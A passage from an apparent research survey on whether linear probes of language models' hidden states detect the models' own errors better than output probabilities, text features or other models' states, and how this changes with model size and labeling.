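Simple features of the text don't always explain a probe's success. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes a control that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer. This control predicted whether a model would endorse its answer, whether it would change it, and whether it would end up with a correct one, with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.59. Popularity doesn't fully explain a probe's success either. In Cheang and colleagues' test, page views, a measure of popularity, were useless for detecting associated hallucinations, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.69.

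Other tasks give the opposite result. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models drew conclusions from sets of premises. Four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every question-only probe when the probes had to transfer. For a 4B model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, also beat an answer probe on hidden states (AUROC 0.95 versus 0.82). The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe.

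Transfer to new subjects is better evidence of self-knowledge. Cencerrado and colleagues' direction outperformed question text outside trivia, and Seo and colleagues' probes still had an advantage on new topics. But a general sense of what is obscure would transfer too, so the comparison with another large model is still necessary.

Lugoloobi and colleagues offer a different defense. The difficulty their probes measure from hidden states differs systematically from human judgments and changes with how the model generates its answer, so the probes must pick up more than what people find hard. Another language model's hidden states might still work just as well, as Ashuach and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest.

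A detector can also be useful for catching errors whether or not it reads self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models, giving it the question and the answer. The trained model predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of only 0.023. The AUROC was 0.86 when it was trained on Llama's record alone.

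The source of the signal matters for oversight, though. If another model's hidden states predict errors equally well, an overseer gains little from access to those of the monitored model. That access matters most when a model has knowledge that other models lack, but on the questions where models disagreed, even probes on a model's own hidden states were weak. The probes may also measure something other than what an overseer needs to know. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that its question-only probe measures whether a correct answer is within the model's reach, not whether the model recognizes its own answer as false.

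### Controls for a comparison across sizes

A study of how self-knowledge changes with size should compare each model's own probe with probes on other models and on a text encoder, and report how far the model's own probe leads the others as well as its AUROC. The other models have to stay the same throughout the study. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to the comparison, Gemma's gap on the GSM1K questions where models disagreed went from −0.035 to −0.133, although Gemma had not changed.

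Researchers should train and test probes on different topics, and they need to refit simple predictors based on length, question type and popularity for each model, since larger models get different questions wrong. For answer probes, they can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes the question's difficulty as a factor. But the questions that a model gets right only some of the time also change with size, so the comparison should use questions that models of every size sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong.

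Finally, the study should report associated and unassociated errors separately. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, and a fraction $s$ of all errors are associated. Its overall AUROC is

$$0.93\,(1-s) + 0.69\,s$$

When 16% of errors are associated, as in Llama 3 8B, this is 0.89. If a larger model learned enough about obscure people that half of its remaining errors were associated, it would fall to 0.81, even though the probe detected each kind of error as well as before.

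## How much the output probabilities already reveal

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states and labeled examples to train on, while output probabilities can be used without either. If these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones as well as a probe does, the probe has not found any hidden self-knowledge, and an overseer might not need access to the hidden states.

### P(True): asking the model to check its answer

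The probability of an answer depends partly on its length and wording. Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) to get around this. A model answers a question, and the researchers then show it the question with its own answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". A model computes a score called a logit for every possible token before converting the scores into probabilities. If $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the logits for the two options, and other tokens are ignored, then

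$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Kadavath and colleagues used the same four base models and much the same tasks as for P(IK). Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers in general, and this difference also grew with size. The larger models did better despite having a harder task, since models of every size were better at judging the small models' answers than the large models' answers. The Brier score did not show the trend on Python problems, because the smallest models nearly always failed those and could get a good score by rejecting everything.

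P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was true helped on short answers, but less on long ones.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with the probability of the chosen option on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. These are the AUROCs with the default prompt:

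| Model | ARC, option probability | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA, option probability | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

P(True) improved by 0.12 between the two Qwen models on both sets, but the largest model tested, DeepSeek, did worse than chance. Phalod concludes that self-verification does not improve steadily with parameter count. That is correct for these five models, but the DeepSeek result is weak evidence about size because the model got only 28% of the ARC questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. It was trained to reason at length, which it could not do in this test.

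The option's output probability was a better signal than P(True) on TruthfulQA for every model. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the two methods sometimes chose different answers and each was scored on its own choices. But P(True) requires a second run of the model, so it is worth using only if it adds information. Adjusting the option's probability for length, however, lowers its AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.75 to 0.56 on ARC and from 0.74 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, and P(True) then looks better on both.

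### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a probe can recognize right answers that the output probabilities rank too low. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For a question $q$ with right candidates $R$ and wrong candidates $W$, a scoring method $S$ gives

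$$K_q = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in R}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This is almost the same as an AUROC computed within a single question. A score can't do well just by recognizing hard questions, because every comparison involves two answers to the same one.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

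| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

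The probe ranks the six answers perfectly but scores them all below 50%, so a system with a 50% cutoff would reject every one.

The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a language model mark them against the known answer, which they added if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on other questions that shared no people, companies or works with the test questions, so it couldn't learn the facts being tested.

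The probe beat all three output scores (answer probability, answer probability adjusted for length, and P(True)) for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best output score is $(K_{\text{probe}} - K_{\text{output}})/K_{\text{output}}$. For example, the gap would be 40% if the output score ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the probe 70%. The measured gap also averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

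P(True) was always the best output score, and it explains Llama's small gap. Llama's answer probabilities were much worse than its probe, so P(True) could often identify a correct answer that Llama was unlikely to produce.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though that answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the known answer had a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, because a random score would put the right answer first one time in six on a question with only five wrong candidates.

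The gap in $K$ is also much larger than the accuracy gained by using the probe to choose answers. Across the three models, taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0% if the known correct answer had always been among the candidates, so much of the probe's potential benefit was lost because the models did not sample that answer.

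The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. An obvious one they didn't try is P(True) with several of the model's own answers in the prompt. On the other hand, they used only one simple kind of probe, and a better one might find more hidden knowledge.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar advantage for hidden states in models from 1B to 70B parameters. Linear models trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The paper did not compare these estimates with output probabilities. Part of the advantage may also come from the known values, which can correct the language model's tendency to guess too high or too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked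 for statistics with no known values in the linear models' training data.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue that most apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave models premises and a proposed conclusion, asked whether the conclusion followed, and told them to reply only YES or NO. They used 600 valid conclusions, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas, and 600 invalid ones, each made by a single change to a valid one. The change usually reversed a claim, for example from "passes" to "does not pass".

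Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, to valid and invalid conclusions alike, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states, trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Many researchers would conclude from this gap alone that the model has information about validity that its answers don't show.

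Villuri and colleagues then checked the logits for the two possible answers and computed the margin between them:

$$m = \ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}}$$

The margin $m$ is the same kind of difference that determines P(True). If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0. All 1,200 margins were above 0, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so the model would always answer YES. But the margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. The model's output therefore contained most of the information that the probe found, but the answers lost it because the threshold of 0 was too low.

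Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.8 and 3.1 and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 2.0. The model answers YES to all four. If it answered YES only when the margin exceeded 2.9, it would get all four right.

Villuri and colleagues made essentially this repair, choosing one threshold using 29 structures and testing it on the one left out. The threshold came out at about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to 0 and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that worked examples mainly improve the calibration of P(True).

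The same tests on larger Qwen3 models gave these results:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

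The probe's lead nearly disappears as the model grows. Free-form accuracy falls between 4B and 8B, even though forced-choice accuracy rises. The 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies, and these counted as wrong. Of the remaining replies, 93.7% were correct. Comparing the probe only with free-form answers would therefore have made a failure to follow the format look like more "hidden knowledge" at 8B than at 4B.

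The threshold also explains much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the order of the options and the answer words for five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUROC of the margin changed much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on another, so an overseer would have to refit it for each prompt.

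Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't, its margin had an AUROC of only 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

It is also unclear how far the probe and the margin measure whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was doing some checking against the premises.

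### What the answer's text gives away

An overseer can also look for errors in the text itself, without any probabilities. When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer predicted correctness better than hidden states did. Their first attempt at this experiment used poor labels, which marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one. With these labels, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.856 on new structures and the visible features reached 0.870, because keyword overlap depends on how long and complete an answer is. The probe's score alone would have looked like strong evidence of internal knowledge. When two language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the visible features did much better than the probe.

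Hidden states are more likely to add information before the answer appears in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a model that runs the same layers several times. In 412 cases, the model had not stated an answer within its first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states up to that point predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. Simple features of the text gave 0.515, and a classifier based on word frequencies gave 0.641. But a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text did better than these simple classifiers, and the probe did not clearly beat it across questions. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so these numbers are rough.

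### Output confidence and probes on trivia

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared probes with output confidence on 500 trivia questions, using seven models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence was the probability of the answer, adjusted for length. The researchers tested the probe at five positions, from just before the answer to its fourth token, and reported the result from the best one.

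| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output confidence | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
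| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Output confidence was better for every model from 410M upward. The paper's results table gives a gap of 0.101 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5 7B. The abstract gives 0.157 for Pythia and the text gives 0.087 for Qwen, but the table's figures are more reliable because they match the AUROCs beside them.

Better probes would probably have scored higher. Each was trained on only a few hundred questions, and none targeted the exact answer token, where Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal. Using only the question, Cencerrado and colleagues' simple direction reached 0.76 on trivia for a model of the same family and size as the last one in the table. If the probe for that last model had scored as high, it would have roughly matched output confidence.

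Roy and colleagues also tested whether shifting hidden states along the direction their probes had found would correct errors. It corrected none in any of the seven models. This isn't very surprising, because the same direction is used for every question. It may carry information about whether the model knows an answer, but it can't supply a missing name or date. Roy and colleagues think probes are mainly useful for flagging questions before the model answers.

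### Whether the findings conflict

The threshold explanation does not account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure depends only on the order of the candidates for each question, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. AUROC also depends only on order, so the fair comparison is with the probe's AUROC lead over the margin in the logic test. As a relative gap, that lead is 8.6% at 0.6B and 0.8% at 8B. For factual recall, the gaps were 12.5% to 57%, a range that includes a smaller test with Qwen3-32B that used 200 samples per question.

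Task difficulty may explain much of the difference. In the logic test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and by 4B the margin is almost perfect, which leaves the probe little to add. The factual questions concern obscure people and products, and the models usually got them wrong. Villuri and colleagues also found a larger gap on a task that a model could only partly do. They asked Qwen3-0.6B to check an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. Longer paths were too hard for the model, and both scores were close to chance.

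Output confidence can also compare answers to different questions well but answers to the same question poorly. A model usually gives its answers to easy questions higher probabilities than its answers to hard ones, which helped output confidence in the trivia test by Roy and colleagues. This doesn't help with two answers to the same question. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and no adjustment for difficulty would change their order.

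Common misconceptions are harder to detect from output scores. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True) and semantic entropy. The model may assign a high probability to a misconception that is common in its training text, both when it answers and when it checks the answer. A probe trained on labeled misconceptions has an advantage, but it may learn only what the misconceptions in one dataset look like.

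A more direct way to measure what hidden states add is to give a predictor the output signals first, then the hidden states as well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. It rose by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, and where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect. Hidden states improved the prediction in all four cases, but the size of the improvement depends as much on the output-based predictor as on the model.

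### The gap at different sizes

In the logic test, the probe's advantage over output probabilities shrinks as the model grows. On trivia, the probe beats output probabilities by 0.008 in the 160M Pythia model but trails them by 0.101 in the 6.9B one. On factual recall, the gap is similar for Qwen3-32B (12.5%) and the much smaller Llama 3 8B (14%), though the models come from different families.

Part of the decline in the logic test occurs because AUROC cannot exceed 1. At 8B, the margin's AUROC was only 0.020 short of a perfect score, so the probe could not lead by more than that. As a share of the margin's shortfall, the probe's lead fell from 67% at 0.6B to 48% at 4B and 40% at 8B, a much gentler decline than the fall in its raw lead from 0.076 to 0.008.

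A small average lead can still matter for catching errors. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of those, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct only about 22 more errors than it introduced. Flagging the cases where they disagreed would give a person about 82 questions to check, and the model would be wrong on about 52 of them.

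## How probe accuracy and calibration change with model size

Most of the size comparisons above involve only two or three models, too few to establish a trend. Wu and Wei, by contrast, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labeled examples. They then fitted a formula that predicts a probe's accuracy from the model's size and the number of labels. Their six tasks mostly concern harmful or manipulative requests. The task closest to self-knowledge is identifying from the hidden states whether a statement is true.

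### The truth task

Wu and Wei took facts from Wikidata5M, a large database, and wrote each one twice, once with the right answer and once with an answer that is right for someone or something else. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, but it becomes false with "United States Marine Corps" instead. This pairing makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognizing certain words. Many publicly available safety datasets lack this protection. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only the presence of words and word pairs had AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00.

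The test set had 36,000 statements about kinds of facts that did not appear in the probes' training data. For instance, the probes had to recognize false statements about who is married to whom after training only on other subjects.

The study compares two probe designs. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads a single layer, after the statement ends. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token and uses the highest score after some smoothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe has 28 times as many weights.

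The models read ready-made statements instead of writing their own answers, so this is not quite a test of self-knowledge. Some of the false statements are also easy to reject without knowing the fact. One gives Korean as the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*, and a model could guess from the title alone that Hindi is more likely. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.85.

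### Probe error and model size

Wu and Wei fit their curves to probe error, since AUROC flattens out as it approaches 1. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, with the all-layer probe and a million labels, the error fits

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. At 7B, this gives 0.15 × 0.652, or about 0.098. At 72B, it gives 0.15 × 0.390, or about 0.059. The measured errors ran from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and none was more than 0.012 from the curve.

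Each doubling of model size reduces the error by about 14%, and a tenfold increase reduces it by 40%. This trend is much stronger than the one Lugoloobi and Russell found for problem difficulty, but halving the error still takes a model about 23 times larger.

### The number of labels

With fewer labels, the error depends on size in a second way. If $D$ is the number of labeled examples, the formula for Qwen2.5 becomes

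$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

A probe with no training has an error of 0.5, and with unlimited labels its error would fall to $E(N)$. The fraction is the share of the gap between these two errors that remains. With 1,000 labels, 56% of the gap remains at 7B and just under 29% at 72B, so the errors are about 0.32 and 0.18.

The larger model's advantage is therefore about 0.14 with 1,000 labels, but only 0.04 with a million. Most of the advantage at 1,000 labels comes from the probe learning faster on the larger model, not from a lower final error. Many other studies train their probes on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so they could find a big improvement with size even if the hidden states of the two models they compared were almost equally informative.

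The label formula is less accurate than the size formula. It predicts that a probe needs about 4,800 labels to cover half the distance at 0.5B and about 400 at 72B, but the measured numbers were 8,200 and 240. Across all sizes and label counts, the label formula's typical error was 0.030 and its largest was 0.115.

More elaborate probes also help less on larger models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe beat the last-token probe by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. With few labels, the simpler last-token probe was better at every size.

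### Differences between families

The other four families also fit a power law, but with different slopes. The table shows the results for the all-layer probe. The last column gives the error that each family's curve predicts for an 8B model.

| Family | Models tested | Exponent | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Predicted error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.057 |
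| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.086 |

Error differs a lot between model families, even at the same size. If error fell with size at the rate seen in Qwen2.5, OLMo-3 would need a model about 18 times larger than 8B to match Qwen3.5's error at 8B. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore easily show a strong size trend, or none at all.

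The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because these families have so few models. Wu and Wei checked how much this matters by fitting the curve to parts of the Qwen2.5 family. Pairs of neighboring sizes gave exponents from −0.08, where the error rises slightly with size, to 0.57, where it falls by a third each time the size doubles. Sets of four neighboring sizes gave a much narrower range, from 0.17 to 0.25.

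These are all base models, whereas most people use instruction-tuned ones. The last-token probe had a lower error on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 at every size, between 0.60 and 0.87 times the base model's, and the slope was similar. So instruction tuning, which tends to damage the calibration of a model's output probabilities, did not make truth harder to read from its hidden states.

### Predicting the next model

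To test whether the curve extrapolates to larger models, Wu and Wei fitted it to the smallest models in a family, using at least three, and predicted the error for the next size up. They repeated this for both probe designs, all six tasks and the three families with enough models. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

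A miss of 0.02 is small if the error is 0.20, but it is a third of an error of 0.06. In relative terms, the formula is imprecise but better than assuming that each model has the same error as the previous one. The formula came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases. The assumption did so in 49%, helped by the small differences between neighboring sizes.

A harder test used only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to predict errors at 32B and 72B. The formula was within 0.02 of the actual error in 68% of the 22 predictions, compared with 23% when assuming no change. This is good evidence that the trend continues over a wide range of sizes. It doesn't show that the trend holds for the largest commercial models, whose hidden states only their developers can read.

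### A decline with size

Aijaz and colleagues found the opposite trend. They collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each one in Arabic and in English. Each model answered every question eight times. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak otherwise.

Linear question-only probes were trained for three of the models to separate known facts from unknown ones. Each probe used 5,000 facts, half of them known. Weak facts were excluded, and the unknown half contained only facts that the model had got wrong all eight times. Both choices made the task easier.

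| Model | AUROC | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.890 | 0.110 |

Only the two Gemma models belong to the same family, so this is one within-family comparison, not a trend across three sizes. But the difference between them is too large to be explained by sampling error with 5,000 facts, and it is larger than the fluctuations Wu and Wei saw between neighboring sizes. Fitting their curve to the two Gemma results would give an exponent of about −0.38, far below their lowest value of −0.08.

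Simple features of the questions explain little of the probes' success. Question length alone separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of at most 0.58, and Wikipedia page views with at most 0.60. When Aijaz and colleagues matched known and unknown questions by length for the 31B model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.831, so length or something related to it helped the probe somewhat.

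### Shared ignorance

The five models mostly failed on the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of facts in both of two sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private" reports that, for models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

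The title is a little misleading because, relative to chance, the models' overlap was greater for known facts than for unknown ones. Most of the facts were unknown to every model, which makes a high overlap in unknown facts likely by chance. Two models that each failed on a random 90% of facts would have an overlap of 0.82 for unknown facts and only 0.05 for known ones. The actual overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times higher than chance for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times higher for known facts.

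An overseer could still use this overlap to find many of a new model's gaps without reading its hidden states. When one model's list marked a fact as unknown, a model from another family also failed on it 76% to 99% of the time, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing. Similarly, Ashuach and colleagues could predict one model's errors from another's hidden states.

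Increasing model size from 12B to 31B parameters raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. Of the facts unknown to the larger model, 98% were also unknown to the smaller one.

### Two more studies at several sizes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested 25 models from five families, ranging from 0.5B to 70B. Like Wu and Wei, they used pre-written text. Every model read the same three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers to questions or responses in conversations. AUROC rose with size in every family. It was between 0.86 and 0.91 for models below 2B and almost 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B.

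The signal depended heavily on one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated text. Cencerrado and colleagues used the same calculation for questions. In three models of 7B to 8B parameters, this direction alone had an AUROC of 0.834, while a linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.952. With the direction removed, a probe performed at chance.

But the direction did not carry over to answers a model wrote itself. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe on ready-made pairs reached 0.943, while the direction from those pairs had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers. A probe trained on the model's own answers might have done much better. Still, the result means that the trend across the 25 models may be a poor guide to how well probes detect errors in normal use, so Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to ready-made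 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested their ICR probe on answers generated by three sizes of Qwen2.5. The probe uses changes in hidden states between layers. In each layer, attention copies information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's parameters. The ICR score compares how attention was distributed across tokens with how strongly the update points toward each token's hidden state, using the same divergence that Cheang and colleagues used to sort hallucinations. A low score suggests that attention drove the update, and a high score suggests that the feed-forward network did. A small neural network predicts whether the answer is a hallucination from the average score at each layer.

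The table shows AUROCs averaged over four datasets, with a correctness probe and an entropy probe for comparison.

| Probe | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR probe | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Correctness probe | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Entropy probe | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

None of the three probes improved much as the models grew nearly fivefold. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength of their method, since it works about equally well at every size. But it also means that errors were not much easier to detect from the hidden states of the larger models.

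### Fixed labels and labels that depend on the model

The studies most likely conflict because they label their examples differently. A statement about Bruce Darnell's military service has the same true-or-false label for every model, but labels for whether a model knows a fact or answers correctly depend on the model.

With fixed labels, a probe can improve just because the model has learned more facts. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts, and a probe has to rank the true version of each fact above a false one. If the probe is always right on facts the model knows and guesses on the rest, it gets $(1-k)/2$ of the pairs wrong. When $k$ rises from 60% to 80%, the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the probe is no better at telling whether the model knows something.

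Facts are labelled as known or unknown separately for each model, so the labels change when a larger model knows more facts. The reported overlaps imply that about half of the facts Gemma-4-31B knew were unknown to the 12B model. These additional facts may be harder to distinguish from unknown ones. If the 31B model's probe did as well on the facts both models knew as the 12B model's probe did overall, an AUROC of about 0.86 on the additional facts would explain the whole decline.

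Wu and Wei tested base versions of the same two Gemma models as Aijaz and colleagues, so the results can be compared fairly directly. On the truth task, Wu and Wei's curve for Gemma-4 gives an error of about 0.063 at 12B and 0.046 at 31B. In Aijaz and colleagues' test, the error rose from 0.077 to 0.110. Model family therefore can't explain the conflict. The number of labels can't explain it either. With 4,000 labels, about as many as Aijaz and colleagues used to train each probe, Wu and Wei's formula still predicts a fall from 0.10 to 0.07. The remaining differences include the labels themselves, the language, the choice of facts and the use of questions instead of statements.

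Other studies fit the same pattern. The table compares AUROCs for the smallest and largest model sizes tested in each study. The figures for Seo and colleagues are averages across the four datasets in their controlled test, and those for Obeso and colleagues come from the linear probe on long responses.

| Study | Labels | Sizes | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei, Qwen2.5 | fixed | 0.5B to 72B | 0.82 | 0.94 |
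| Lee and colleagues | fixed | below 2B to 70B | 0.86–0.91 | 0.98 |
| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* | fixed | 0.6B to 8B | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama | depend on model | 8B to 70B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ICR probe | depend on model | 3B to 14B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Seo and colleagues, Llama | depend on model | 8B to 70B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Aijaz and colleagues, Gemma | depend on model | 12B to 31B | 0.92 | 0.89 |

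The studies with fixed labels mostly cover a wider range of sizes, but that doesn't explain the difference. Seo and colleagues' AUROC fell slightly from 0.71 between 8B and 70B. It would have risen to about 0.82 if error had fallen at Qwen2.5's rate on the truth task. Cencerrado and colleagues' 70B model gave their best trivia result, but by a small margin. The clearest improvements with model-dependent labels occur at very small sizes, where Roy and colleagues' probe on a 160M model was close to chance.

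Two further results from Wu and Wei support the idea that knowledge drives the trend with fixed labels. First, error fell during training even though the model's size stayed the same. For OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error was 0.286 early in training, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Second, they tested models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A Qwen3.5 model with 35B parameters, 3B of them active, had an error of 0.044. The family's curve gives 0.028 for an ordinary 35B model and 0.089 for a 3B one, so the error was closer to that of a model of its full size, as one would expect if its inactive parameters still store facts.

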